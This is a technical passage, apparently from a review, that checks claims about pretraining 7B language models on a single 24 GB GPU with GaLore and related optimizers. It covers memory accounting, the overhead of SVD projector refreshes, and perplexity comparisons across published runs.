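With checkpointing, the GPU keeps only the input to each layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, which takes 0.26 MB per token across the model. It recomputes the other activations one layer at a time during the backward pass. This leaves the logits as the largest item. The GPU frees their memory before the backward pass reaches the layers, so the recomputed activations can reuse it.

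These counts agree well with the limits in *GaLore*, which reports that a 24 GB card can fit up to about 500 tokens without checkpointing and up to 4,096 with it. In the table, these two limits need nearly the same memory, 2.6 and 2.4 GB respectively.

Zhao and colleagues' 58 GB estimate includes 2 GB for activations with a sequence of 2,048 tokens. By this count, a sequence of that length needs more than 10 GB without checkpointing, which would bring ordinary training to about 65 GB. The 2 GB is more realistic for a few hundred tokens, or for a full-length sequence with checkpointing.

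Sequence length can also affect memory use, even when the total number of tokens is the same. In attention, each of LLaMA's 32 heads independently computes a weight from each position to the other positions. Software that stores these weights needs memory proportional to the square of the sequence length. One BF16 copy across all layers takes 0.13 GB for a 256-token sequence and 8.6 GB for a 2,048-token sequence. Modern attention routines such as FlashAttention compute the weights block by block and never store them all, so sixteen sequences of 256 tokens need about as much memory as two of 2,048.

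Zhao and colleagues trained all their models on sequences of at most 256 tokens, which is short by the standards of finished models. The 256-token batch in the memory measurement therefore amounts to a single sequence.

A larger vocabulary increases the memory needed for logits, weights and optimizer state. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, four times as many as LLaMA 7B. For 4,096 tokens, the logits and their copies would take 5.3 GB instead of 1.3 GB, unless the software computes the loss in slices. The embedding and output matrices together grow to 1.05 billion weights, and GaLore does not compress their optimizer state.

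The claim on GaLore's project page that Llama 8B can train on a single RTX 4090 looks doubtful at rank 1,024, the rank used in the 7B experiments. At that rank, the weights take 16.1 GB, the optimizer state takes 7.5 GB, and the gradient of the embedding matrix alone takes 1.1 GB. The card has 25.8 billion bytes of memory, so about 1.2 GB is left for activations, logits and the training software. A lower rank would free some memory.

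### What the GaLore measurement covers

The 22.0 GB figure in *GaLore* comes from a run on a single A100, which has far more memory than the run needed. Zhao and colleagues used per-layer updates, a token batch of 256, and 8-bit Adam on the projected gradients. They did not use checkpointing or offloading.

Measuring memory use on a bigger GPU is reasonable because the weights and activations would be the same size on a gaming card. However, it can miss problems that appear only when memory is nearly full, such as having no single free block that is large enough.

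The 22.0 GB measurement also used a different setup from the training run that produced *GaLore*'s perplexity figures. According to the code repository for *GaLore*, its per-layer updates work only on a single GPU. The 7B training run used 64 GPUs, so it probably kept its gradients until the end of the backward pass. The update is mathematically the same either way, apart from complications such as gradient clipping.

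### How much of the saving comes from projection

GaLore uses 24.5 GB less memory than 8-bit Adam. *GaLore* attributes 13.5 GB of this saving to per-layer updates and 9.6 GB to projection, but does not explain the remaining 1.4 GB.

The 13.5 GB matches 6.74 billion gradients at two bytes each. The 9.6 GB looks slightly too high. Zhao and colleagues describe it as 65.5% of the optimizer state, which would mean that 8-bit Adam stores 14.7 GB, but two one-byte averages per weight take only 13.5 GB. GaLore's optimizer state takes 5.6 GB when the embedding and output matrices are included, so projection saves closer to 8 GB. By that estimate, per-layer updates account for more than 60% of the total saving.

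Since per-layer updates don't depend on projection, a fair test of projection would give them to 8-bit Adam too. *GaLore* includes this comparison for a one-billion-parameter model, again at a token batch of 256:

| | All weights updated together (GB) | Per-layer updates (GB) | Difference (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 13.60 | 9.63 | 3.97 |
| Adafactor | 13.15 | 10.32 | 2.83 |
| 8-bit Adam | 9.54 | 6.93 | 2.61 |
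| 8-bit GaLore | 7.95 | 5.63 | 2.32 |

Adafactor is an older optimizer that stores a compressed form of Adam's second average. The gradients of this model take about 2.6 GB, which is almost exactly the amount 8-bit Adam saves. AdamW saves more, probably because updating all the weights together also requires large temporary arrays.

With per-layer updates, 8-bit Adam needs 6.93 GB of memory, a gigabyte less than GaLore needs without them. Switching from ordinary 8-bit Adam to GaLore with per-layer updates saves 3.91 GB. The per-layer updates account for between 59% and 67% of that saving, depending on whether they are added before or after GaLore.

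The same measurements show how much memory the estimates leave out. With per-layer updates, AdamW, 8-bit Adam and 8-bit GaLore each use 1.7 to 1.8 GB more than their weights and optimizer state. This excess hardly depends on the optimizer, which is consistent with it being activations and general software overhead. At seven billion parameters, the excess rises to 2.9 GB, mostly because the activations are larger.

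The 24 GB claim still depends on projection. Without it, 8-bit Adam with per-layer updates needs 27.0 GB for weights and optimizer state alone, more than the card's 25.8 GB. GaLore without per-layer updates doesn't fit either, because it needs about 35 GB.

The answer depends on the card. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory (34.4 billion bytes), and 8-bit Adam with per-layer updates should need about 30 billion bytes. That card could probably pretrain LLaMA 7B with a small token batch and no projection, which would avoid both the projection's approximation and the computation its SVDs require.

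*LoQT* (2024) can also use per-layer updates to reduce memory. It trains low-rank matrices and periodically merges them into quantized weights. Its abstract claims that it can efficiently train models of up to seven billion parameters on a 24 GB GPU, and that per-layer updates make 13 billion feasible on the same hardware.

### Measurements by other groups

*Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed independent breakdown of memory use. They pretrained LLaMA 7B on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. The GPU processed 16 sequences at a time and accumulated gradients over 32 such batches, for 512 sequences per update. They compared ordinary training with GaLore and with LISA, which trains only the embedding matrix, the output matrix and a few randomly chosen layers at a time (here, two of the 32).

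| GB | Weights | Gradients | Optimizer state | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.55 | 12.55 | 25.10 | 14.66 | 64.86 |
| GaLore, r = 128 | 12.55 | 12.55 | 1.73 | 4.40 | 31.23 |
| LISA | 12.55 | 1.24 | 2.48 | 3.29 | 19.56 |

A gigabyte here is 2^30 bytes, so these totals are about 7% higher in billions of bytes. The 12.55 GB for weights, for example, is 13.5 billion bytes.

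GaLore doesn't fit on a 24 GB card here, even with a rank one-eighth of that in the original 7B run, only because the gradients take up 12.55 GB. Yang and colleagues have to store these gradients because they use gradient accumulation, though they present the problem as a limitation of GaLore. With per-layer updates instead, the total would be about 19 GB.

The 1.73 GB of optimizer state matches a count of BF16 averages for all the matrices, excluding the projectors. At this low rank, the embedding and output matrices account for more than half of it, so lowering the rank further would save little.

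"Other" covers activations, caches and system memory. It falls from 14.66 GB to 4.40 GB when GaLore replaces ordinary Adam. The batch size is the same, so activations can't explain the difference. Temporary arrays in the optimizer step are a likely cause, as with AdamW in the one-billion-parameter test.

LISA reduces memory use to 19.56 GB while still accumulating gradients, because frozen layers need neither gradients nor optimizer state. That makes it an alternative worth considering for a single card. But Yang and colleagues used the 7B model only to measure memory. Their pretraining comparison used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so the quality of a 7B model trained this way remains unknown.

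Su, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured a much smaller saving from GaLore in *GaLore 2*, a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers. They trained Llama 3 8B on two GPUs, sharding the weights, gradients and optimizer state so that each GPU held half. With one sequence of 2,048 tokens, AdamW used 77.64 GB per GPU and GaLore used 72.84 GB, or 6% less. At 4,096 tokens, GaLore used 77.45 GB. The comparison has no figure for AdamW at 4,096 tokens, presumably because it ran out of memory.

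The saving is small partly because the optimizer state is sharded, so each GPU gets only half of the reduction. But the storage formula still predicts a saving of about 9 GB per GPU with averages in BF16, and more with 32-bit averages. Peak memory depends on the moment in a step when the most memory is in use, so a temporary need, such as during an SVD, could have hidden some of the saving. Su and colleagues repeat the claim that GaLore enables pretraining on a single RTX 4090, but their own GaLore runs needed three times that card's memory on each of two GPUs. Longer sequences, a larger vocabulary and the lack of 8-bit averages all contributed to the higher memory use.

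Activations can quickly use up the memory an optimizer saves. On 80 GB A100s, Zhu and colleagues report about 79 GB for AdamW with four sequences per GPU, compared with about 70 GB for APOLLO and 68 GB for APOLLO-Mini with sixteen. Weights and gradients account for at most 27 GB of APOLLO-Mini's total and optimizer state for about 1 GB, so about 40 GB must have gone to activations and temporary memory. The 12 GB claim for the same optimizer assumes INT8 weights, per-layer updates and a single sequence.

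### What the estimates leave out

Estimates built from parameter counts miss several things, some trivial and some large enough to stop a run:

- The scale factors of quantized numbers take up space. At four bytes for each block of 256, they add 1.6% to an 8-bit average, or less than 0.1 GB for GaLore. The scales and offsets for Q-GaLore's weights add 0.1 to 0.2 GB.
- An SVD needs working space. Standard routines run in 32-bit numbers, so for the largest projected gradient they need a 180 MB copy and about 250 MB for the results, plus scratch memory. With per-layer updates, the SVDs for the top layer run while the activations of all the layers below are still in memory.
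- A 32-bit master copy of LLaMA 7B's weights would take 27 GB, more than the whole card. The single-card claims therefore depend on training without one.
- Memory becomes fragmented. The training software reserves blocks and reuses them, and over time the free space can end up in pieces too small for the next large array. A run can then fail even though the total free memory would be enough.
- The GPU's driver and libraries take some memory before training starts, often several hundred megabytes. If the card also drives a monitor, the desktop and browser take more. Servers don't have this problem, but many owners of gaming cards do.

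Some memory is hard to attribute even after measurement. A chart in *LoQT* divides a 13B model's memory use into the model, the optimizer, the gradients, the forward pass and a category labelled "Unknown".

### Runs on actual 24 GB cards

The command in the *GaLore* repository uses 22.8 GB with activation checkpointing and sixteen sequences of 256 tokens, which total 4,096 tokens, the limit in the paper. An estimate from the tensor shapes gives 21.8 GB for the same setup, which leaves 1 GB for the software.

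FEDML, which has a distributed training platform, trained LLaMA 7B using GaLore with activation checkpointing, sixteen sequences at a time, in what appears to be the same configuration. On an RTX 3090, an older gaming card that also has 24 GB, the run used 94% of the memory, or about 22.6 GB, and completed 200 steps in ten hours. On an 80 GB A100, a similar run used less than 30% of the memory over 1,100 steps.

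This is better evidence for the memory claim than the original A100 measurement, because an outside group got the configuration to run on a gaming card. The run covered only 200 of the 150,000 steps in the full schedule, but that is enough to test memory, because GaLore computes an SVD for every projected matrix on the first step and a shortage of working space would have shown up immediately. Such a short run can't rule out slow memory fragmentation over days or weeks.

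With 94% of the card's memory in use, about 1.5 GB was free. That is enough for a machine without a monitor and might be enough for a light desktop. Anyone who needs more room can process fewer sequences at once or lower the rank. Lowering the rank from 1,024 to 512 frees 2.6 GB of optimizer state.

FEDML did not test Q-GaLore or APOLLO, but the memory count makes their claims plausible for small token batches. If the software needs about 1.3 GB, as it seems to for GaLore, Q-GaLore would use around 14 GB of the 17.2 billion bytes on a 16 GB card. APOLLO-Mini with INT8 weights would use around 11 GB of the 12.9 billion bytes on a 12 GB card. On a 24 GB card, the quantized APOLLO-Mini would leave about 16 GB for activations, enough for about 28,000 tokens at a time with checkpointing.

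The *GaLore* command specifies 512 sequences per update, which means accumulating gradients over 32 batches of sixteen. But the code example for per-layer updates doesn't carry gradients from one batch to the next. If the full script works the same way, the 22.8 GB figure applies to updates from sixteen sequences, not 512.

Su and colleagues describe a form of gradient accumulation that saves memory by summing the compressed gradients instead of the full ones. The sum adds n × r numbers for each projected matrix. For LLaMA 7B at r = 1,024, that is 3.2 GB in BF16, plus 0.5 GB for the embedding and output matrices, whose gradients stay at full size. Adding this to the 22.8 GB would exceed the card's capacity. At r = 512, the sum would need 2.1 GB and the optimizer state would also shrink, so the whole run would fit in about 22.4 GB.

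## Timing evidence: what repeated SVDs cost

How long a training step takes is a separate question from whether a 7B model fits on a gaming card. GaLore adds two kinds of work to training. At each step, it compresses each gradient and maps the result back, using two matrix multiplications that a GPU does quickly. Every T steps, it also recomputes its projectors, which takes one SVD for each of the 224 projected matrices in LLaMA 7B (seven in each of 32 layers).

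Papers disagree widely about how much time these refreshes take. *GaLore* calls the time negligible, at under 10%, while Zhu and colleagues call it "prohibitive" for matrices as large as those in language models. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how much text the GPU processes between updates.

### Why an SVD is slow on a GPU

Suppose a gradient has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n. An SVD in effect compares every row with every other row to find the gradient's strongest directions. Comparing about m² pairs, with n multiplications each, takes computation that grows as m²n. Zhu and colleagues write this as mn², which is the same rule if n is the shorter side. Doubling both sides of a matrix multiplies the computation for its SVD by eight but the number of weights by only four.

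For a 4,096 × 11,008 gradient, m²n is 185 billion, and the sum over all 224 matrices is 2.7 × 10¹³. Standard algorithms need roughly 10 to 20 times that many operations, so a full refresh takes up to about 5 × 10¹⁴. Part of this work is wasted because GaLore keeps only 1,024 of the 4,096 directions that a standard SVD finds. A training step on 4,096 tokens takes 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, at six operations per weight per token. A refresh therefore needs about as much arithmetic as three training steps, but in practice it takes as long as several hundred steps.

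GPUs are fast at large matrix multiplications, where thousands of independent calculations run at once and reuse the same numbers. Less of an SVD can be done this way. The usual method first reduces the matrix to a narrow band around its diagonal, then to just two diagonals, and then computes the strengths and directions. In the first stage, the algorithm must finish a narrow block of columns before it can update the rest of the matrix. *Efficient GPU-Centered Singular Value Decomposition Using the Divide-and-Conquer Method* (2025) attributes the poor speed of older software to slow processing of these blocks and frequent transfers between the GPU and the main processor. Its redesigned algorithm, which keeps the heavy work on the GPU, ran up to 7.47 times as fast as Nvidia's library on a V100, an older data-centre card.

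The second stage is limited by memory speed. It transforms the matrix from the left and from the right, and one of the two requires irregular memory access however the matrix is stored. According to *Accelerating Bidiagonalization of Banded Matrices through Memory-Aware Bulge-Chasing on GPUs* (2025), research on this stage lagged because people believed GPUs could not speed up memory-bound algorithms.

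### Measured refresh times

Zhang and colleagues timed a refresh of all the projectors in LLaMA 7B at about 10 minutes on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, or about 2.7 seconds per matrix. If a refresh takes 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, the card ran at about 2% of its peak speed for 32-bit numbers. Su and colleagues report up to 20 minutes per refresh for a model of the same size. Differences in hardware and software could explain the gap.

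The most useful timings come from Zhu and colleagues, who measured the optimizer step separately from the backward pass on one A100. They averaged over 400 steps after 100 warm-up steps and refreshed the projectors every 200 steps. They used sequences of 1,024 tokens and the largest batch that fit in memory with AdamW, which was sixteen sequences for a 1B model and four for a 7B model.

| Seconds per step | 1B model, 16,384 tokens | 7B model, 4,096 tokens |
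|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | 1.069 | 0.712 |
| AdamW | 0.036 | 0.173 |
| APOLLO | 0.051 | 0.159 |
| APOLLO-Mini | 0.048 | 0.142 |
| GaLore | 0.371 | 2.874 |
| Fira | 0.421 | 3.086 |

Fira is a variant of GaLore that adds back a rescaled version of what the projection loses. It relies on the same SVDs.

On the 7B model, GaLore's optimizer step takes 17 times as long as AdamW's and four times as long as the backward pass. Nearly all of that time must go to refreshes. If an ordinary GaLore step takes about 0.16 seconds, like APOLLO's, the remaining 2.7 seconds per step add up to nine minutes over 200 steps, close to the 10 minutes on the A6000.

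The same calculation for the 1B model gives about 66 seconds per refresh, an eighth of the 7B model's time. The m²n rule predicts an eleventh, so it is only approximate, but it explains why refreshes that are tolerable in small experiments become a burden at seven billion parameters.

### When refreshes matter

Let S be the time for one full refresh, T the number of steps between refreshes, and t the time for a step without a refresh. Then

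extra time per step = S / T

relative slowdown = S / (T × t)

With S at 10 minutes and T at 200, refreshes add an average of 3 seconds per step. This amount doesn't depend on how many tokens the step processes, because the gradient of a weight matrix has the same shape for any number of tokens. The time t, however, grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens.

Zhu and colleagues' measurements give a value for t. The table does not list the forward pass, but it normally takes about half as long as the backward pass. For 4,096 tokens, the two passes then take 1.07 seconds, and the optimizer adds 0.17. A larger batch repeats the two passes before a single update:

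| Tokens per update on one A100 | Step without refresh (s) | Refresh cost per step (s) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 242% |
| 16,384 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 68% |
| 131,072 | 34.4 | 3.0 | 9% |

At the batch size used in *GaLore*, 131,072 tokens, SVD refreshes take less than 10% of training time. At 4,096 tokens, they take more than twice as long as everything else combined. Refreshes and everything else take equal time at about 11,000 tokens.

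*GaLore* says the SVD overhead is under 10% "compared to other memory-efficient training techniques such as memory offloading", which could mean less than a tenth of the training time or less than a tenth of the overhead of offloading. Only the first reading can be checked against these timings, and it holds for large batches.

Repeated SVDs add relatively high overhead on a consumer card. To fit in 24 GB, GaLore has to update weights layer by layer, which rules out ordinary gradient accumulation and limits each update to about 4,096 tokens. The RTX 4090 has roughly half the A100's BF16 speed, and activation checkpointing adds recomputation, so a step might take 2.5 to 3 seconds. If an SVD refresh also takes about 10 minutes on that card, refreshes would roughly double the training time. The relative slowdown would be smaller than on the A100 only because the rest of each step takes longer.

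On a cluster, the slowdown from SVDs depends on how many tokens each GPU processes between updates, so a large total batch doesn't necessarily prevent it. Zhao and colleagues used 64 GPUs with 2,048 tokens each, enough for perhaps 0.7 seconds of work per step. If every GPU had computed every SVD, the refreshes would have added 3 seconds per step. Dividing the 224 matrices among the GPUs would leave each with at most four and reduce the slowdown to about 8%, plus the time needed to exchange the results.

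Su and colleagues trained with about a million tokens per update, but they used 256 H100s, which again leaves 4,096 tokens per GPU. They refreshed every 500 steps. At 20 minutes per refresh, that would have added an average of 2.4 seconds to each step, which otherwise takes an H100 well under a second. Even with this very large batch, they needed either a faster SVD or a way to split the work across GPUs.

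### GaLore's 17% figure

*GaLore* also reports a measured slowdown of 17%. It comes from a 1B model trained on a single GPU with 256 tokens at a time, and the comparison is with 8-bit Adam using per-layer updates. The full set of speeds for the 8-bit methods and AdamW is:

| Tokens per second | All weights updated together | Per-layer updates |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1,257 | 1,354 |
| 8-bit Adam | 1,570 | 1,205 |
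| 8-bit GaLore | 1,109 | 1,020 |

With per-layer updates, GaLore processes 15% fewer tokens per second than 8-bit Adam, so it takes 18% longer to process the same text. Both figures are close to 17%.

GaLore's measured slowdown depends heavily on the baseline. Per-layer updates slow 8-bit Adam by 23%, though they speed AdamW up slightly. Ordinary 8-bit Adam processes 1,570 tokens per second. GaLore with per-layer updates is 35% slower than that, so the same training takes 54% longer. This comparison is the relevant one if the GPU can hold ordinary 8-bit Adam. If it can't, the 17% figure is more relevant, as long as it covers everything GaLore does.

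GaLore's 17% overhead almost certainly excludes the refreshes. At 1,020 tokens per second, a 256-token step takes a quarter of a second. Zhu and colleagues' timings on the same type of GPU imply that refreshes alone add an average of 0.33 seconds per step at this model size, or 66 seconds per refresh. GaLore's step was only 0.04 seconds longer than 8-bit Adam's, which allows for a refresh of under 8 seconds. The 17% is therefore best read as the added time for projecting gradients between refreshes.

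*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 24 optimizers, reports that this overhead can be even lower. On a 1B model, the optimizer step took 15.3 milliseconds with GaLore, 18.6 with AdamW and 28.7 with APOLLO. GaLore can be faster than AdamW because it runs Adam on far fewer numbers, which saves more time than its extra multiplications add. But Zhu and colleagues measured 371 milliseconds for GaLore at the same model size, 24 times as long. If the shorter time included refreshes every 200 steps, each full refresh would have taken at most about 3 seconds. The benchmark more likely timed only steps without a refresh.

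*SparseLoRA* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with GaLore took 1.58 times as long as with LoRA when GaLore's periodic SVDs were left out, and 13.72 times as long when they were included. Fine-tuning uses other batch sizes and settings, so these ratios don't carry over to pretraining. Still, the gap between them makes it hard to accept any GaLore timing that doesn't make clear whether it includes the SVDs.

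### Fewer SVDs

The simplest remedy is to leave more steps between SVD refreshes. At 10 minutes per refresh, a run of 150,000 steps needs 125 hours for its 750 refreshes if they happen every 200 steps (T = 200). At T = 1,000, the 150 refreshes take 25 hours, which is the figure Zhu and colleagues give. The same change reduces the slowdown on an A100 with 4,096 tokens per update from 242% to 48%.

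Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that an interval of 1,000 steps does little harm, but they used a small model and 131,000 tokens per update. A single-card run with 4,096 tokens per update might tolerate a longer interval, because 1,000 of its steps cover only as much text as about 31 of theirs. But GaLore computes each projector from one batch's gradient, which is noisier when the batch is small. Keeping a bad projector for thousands of steps could hurt training, so the best interval for small batches needs its own test.

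Q-GaLore refreshes a layer's projector less often only if the projector has stopped changing much. Zhang and colleagues calculated the saving for a 7B run with 300 refreshes, one every 500 steps. These would take 50 hours, and doing only 36% of the SVDs would cut that to 18. However, the 36% comes from the 130-million-parameter model, and the projectors of a 7B model may settle at a different rate.

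Q-GaLore loses some of this time by constantly converting between its INT8 weights and its BF16 activations and gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured its throughput as 14.64% lower than GaLore's.

Whether Q-GaLore is faster overall depends on the batch size. At T = 200, lazy refreshes save an average of 1.9 seconds per step. If converting the weights adds 14.64% to a 1.2-second step, that is about 0.2 seconds, so Q-GaLore saves much more time than it adds. For a 34-second step, the same percentage is 5 seconds, more than the refreshes took in the first place. The true figure for large batches is probably lower, since converting the weights takes the same time regardless of how many tokens are processed at once. Still, Q-GaLore's main benefit is saving memory, and it saves time only where refreshes take up a large part of the total.

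### Faster SVDs

Su and colleagues replaced the exact SVD with a randomized one, which looks only for the strongest directions:

1. Multiply the gradient by a thin random matrix with slightly more than r columns. Each column of the result is a random mixture of the gradient's columns, and the strongest directions dominate these mixtures.
2. Make the resulting columns perpendicular to one another and of unit length.
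3. Compress the gradient onto them and compute an exact SVD of the smaller matrix.

The main computation now takes about mnr operations instead of m²n. When r is a quarter of m, this reduces the arithmetic only about fourfold, but more of it is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently. Su and colleagues found the randomized method 15 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy. Their training curves for several sizes of Llama model matched those of standard GaLore.

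This would cut a 10-minute refresh to 40 seconds and a 20-minute refresh to 80 seconds. The next table shows each remedy applied to a 7B model on an A100, with 4,096 tokens per update and an exact refresh of 10 minutes. Refreshes are 200 steps apart unless the table gives another interval.

| Method | Refresh cost per step (s) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SVD | 3.0 | 242% |
| Exact SVD, lazy refreshes | 1.1 | 88% |
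| Exact SVD every 1,000 steps | 0.6 | 48% |
| Randomized SVD | 0.2 | 16% |
| Randomized SVD, lazy refreshes | 0.07 | 6% |

The last row assumes that the two savings multiply. They should, since one reduces the number of SVDs and the other reduces the time each one takes. If they do, refreshes would take less than 10% of training time, even with the small batches of a single card.

Any SVD can return a direction or its exact opposite, and a minor drawback of the randomized SVD is that it makes successive projectors even less consistent. If a direction flips, the old value in Adam's average M points the wrong way. Su and colleagues report that this destabilises training when the projector is refreshed very often but is negligible at intervals of 200 to 500 steps, by which time the gradient has changed a good deal anyway.

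Miao, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Lotus*, also use a randomized SVD, but the timing of their refreshes depends on the gradient. Their method compares the direction of the current compressed gradient with its direction just after the last refresh, and computes a new projector if the average movement per step falls below a threshold. They estimate that pretraining a 3B model on a single RTX 4090, using an 8-bit optimizer and per-layer updates, takes 30% less time than with GaLore. This estimate is for a model less than half the size of LLaMA 7B, but it is for the kind of card in GaLore's claim.

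*Lotus* uses its faster SVDs to refresh the projectors more often. In fine-tuning tests at rank 4, it computed 11,614 projectors, compared with GaLore's 3,536. The randomized SVD alone left the average score unchanged at 85.89, and adding the adaptive schedule raised it to 87.28. In pretraining, a 1B model reached a perplexity of 15.33, compared with 15.64 for GaLore. Extra refreshes may therefore be worth some of the time a faster SVD saves, though the adaptive schedule adds two settings to tune, the threshold and how often to check it.

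These results suggest the SVD problem is solvable, though later papers still cite it as an obstacle. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026), from October, calls the SVD a significant bottleneck that makes GaLore hard to scale. That description fits the original method but is much less accurate for a version that uses a randomized SVD.

### Methods without SVDs

A random projector takes almost no computation to produce, but GaLore works badly with one. Su and colleagues found that it reduced quality significantly, as did Zhu and colleagues in their tests. One compromise is to switch from SVDs to random projections partway through training. Zhu and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which random projections compress gradients well in the later stages, but the early stages still need SVDs. They also cite a method from Liang and colleagues that replaces the periodic SVD with online PCA, which adjusts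 the existing projector as new gradients arrive. LoRA-Pre, the 2026 method that stores Adam's averages as products of thin matrices, has no projector to refresh.

APOLLO avoids the problem because it uses its random projection only to estimate step sizes. On the 7B model, its optimizer step took 0.159 seconds, slightly less than AdamW's 0.173. But AdamW was faster in Zhu and colleagues' 1B test and in the *OmniOpt* benchmark, and Miao and colleagues estimated that APOLLO is slower than *Lotus*. At seven billion parameters, though, the difference between APOLLO and AdamW is tiny compared with the time GaLore's exact SVDs take.

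Zhu and colleagues report that APOLLO trained a 7B model about twice as fast as GaLore and three times as fast as AdamW on eight A100s. Each update used 512 sequences of 256 tokens, so each GPU processed 16,384 tokens. The formula gives a refresh overhead of 68% for this setup, so refreshes could account for much of GaLore's disadvantage. APOLLO also fitted more sequences on each GPU at once. Its gain over AdamW, which computes no SVDs, comes from using the freed memory for larger batches, which is possible only to a limited extent on a 24 GB card.

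APOLLO may perform worse on longer sequences. Li and colleagues found that it had the best perplexity of 24 optimizers on a 1B model trained with 256-token sequences, at 13.53, compared with 14.29 for GaLore and 14.48 for AdamW. But APOLLO came last of twelve on a standard transformer of the same size trained on a different dataset with sequences of about 32,000 tokens, at 25.29 compared with 18.90 for AdamW. The second test did not include GaLore, so it is unclear whether APOLLO's random projection or its coarse step sizes caused the drop. Zhu and colleagues had found that APOLLO matched or beat AdamW at 1,024 tokens, but with a smaller model. APOLLO currently looks like the simplest way to avoid the SVD for the short sequences that fit most easily on a gaming card.

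## Training runs on clusters, and the batch size one card allows

The number of tokens per update determines the overhead of SVD refreshes and how far the published quality results apply to a single card. Those results come mainly from 7B runs in four papers, and every run used at least 131,000 tokens per update, far more than a 24 GB card can process at once.

### The 7B runs

| Method | Hardware | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per update | Compared with |
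|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaLore | 64 A100s | 19.7 | 131,072 | 8-bit Adam, same paper |
| Q-GaLore | Unclear | 5.2 | About 131,000 | Figures from the GaLore paper |
| APOLLO | 8 A100s | 19.7 | 131,072 | Figures from the GaLore paper |
| GaLore 2 | 256 H100s | 500 | 1,048,576 | 8-bit Adam, same paper |

The first three used C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, so their perplexities can go side by side:

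| Tokens (billions) | 5.2 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 19.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit Adam | 18.09 | 15.47 | 14.83 | 14.61 |
| 8-bit GaLore | 17.94 | 15.39 | 14.95 | 14.65 |
| Q-GaLore | 18.83 | | | |
| APOLLO | 17.55 | 14.39 | 13.23 | 13.02 |
| APOLLO-Mini | 18.03 | 14.60 | 13.32 | 13.09 |

GaLore was slightly ahead of 8-bit Adam for the first half of the run and slightly behind at the end, by only about 0.003 in the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). Zhao and colleagues ran each method once and tuned neither, so it is impossible to tell whether the gap is real or how well either method would have done with better settings. They did tune the learning rate on smaller models, where GaLore's main results were slightly behind ordinary training, by 0.82 points of perplexity at 60 million parameters and 0.08 at one billion. Doubling the rank of the one-billion-parameter run from 512 to 1,024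 put GaLore ahead.

Q-GaLore's only 7B result comes from 40,000 steps into a planned 150,000, when it was 0.89 points behind GaLore. Zhang and colleagues described the run as still in progress in their July 2024 paper. They had lowered the peak learning rate from 0.005 to 0.004 to keep the INT8 weights stable, and they suggest this may have slowed early progress. The smaller models did finish training. Q-GaLore matched GaLore at 60 million parameters but was 0.84 points behind at 350 million and 0.61 behind at one billion, so INT8 weights seem to make models slightly worse even after full training.

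Zhang and colleagues also write that Q-GaLore's low memory use allowed the pretraining experiments "to be conducted on a single Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti". This more likely refers to a test of whether training fits in memory than to the 40,000-step run. A 16 GB card can't process the run's batch of 131,000 tokens at once, and accumulating full gradients over smaller batches would take 13.5 GB on top of 6.7 GB for the weights. If the run did take place on that card, it would be the first large piece of 7B pretraining on a consumer GPU.

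Zhu and colleagues gave each optimizer about 15 days on eight A100s. Only APOLLO and APOLLO-Mini completed the 150,000 steps in that time, so they took the final GaLore and 8-bit Adam figures from the GaLore paper. APOLLO's lead of about 1.6 points is large, but the comparison is with a single untuned run by another group.

The APOLLO runs also kept their weights in BF16, whereas the lowest memory claim, training in under 12 GB, depends on INT8 weights. Zhu and colleagues report perplexities for APOLLO with INT8 weights only up to 350 million parameters, so there is no quality result for it at seven billion. At 350 million, INT8 weights raised APOLLO-Mini's perplexity from 17.18 to 18.90, slightly worse than AdamW's 18.80.

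The strongest evidence for GaLore comes from Su and colleagues, who trained on 500 billion tokens, about 74 per weight. They tried several values of GaLore's scale factor on the first 10 billion tokens and kept the most stable one. GaLore's validation loss was slightly higher than 8-bit Adam's for the first 150 billion tokens, lower between about 200 and 380 billion, and close to it at the end.

Su and colleagues also gave both models a set of standard tests, but many of these can't distinguish the two. On MMLU, a four-choice exam, GaLore scored 0.25 and the baseline 0.26, while guessing gives 0.25. GaLore's apparent advantage in recognising paraphrases comes mostly from a yes-or-no test on which it scored 0.53 and the baseline 0.48. The tests on which both models clearly beat guessing are more useful. Both models scored 0.49 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a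 passage. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, GaLore scored 0.52 and the baseline 0.54.

This is good evidence that projection at rank 1,024 can work over a long run with large batches. It is less reassuring for short runs, because GaLore was behind for the first 150 billion tokens. A single gaming card would take more than a year to process that many.

### How strong was the baseline?

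Two groups that did not develop GaLore tested it in 2025, and both found that well-tuned ordinary training did better.

In *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025) followed GaLore's setup on models of up to one billion parameters, using the same dataset, sequence length and batch size. They searched widely for good settings on the smaller models but had enough compute for only a few attempts at one billion. They also added Stable-SPAM, a version of Adam that limits unusually large gradients and regularly resets its averages to zero.

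| Perplexity | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 30.05 | 23.13 | 18.76 | 16.52 |
| Stable-SPAM | 28.77 | 22.20 | 16.80 | 13.97 |
| GaLore | 34.58 | 25.31 | 19.37 | 15.57 |

At one billion parameters, GaLore beats plain Adam but is 1.6 points behind Stable-SPAM. Glentis and colleagues also plotted perplexity against computation and concluded that GaLore "appears to scale less efficiently". They attribute this to the information lost in projection.

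Stable-SPAM's 1B result also casts doubt on the 7B baseline. Its 1B model reached a perplexity of 13.97 after 13.1 billion tokens, while the 7B model trained with 8-bit Adam reached 14.61 with about eight times as much computation on the same kind of data. A well-tuned 7B model should have reached a much lower perplexity. GaLore therefore nearly matched a weak run at 7B, and that weakness probably explains part of APOLLO's lead over the same run.

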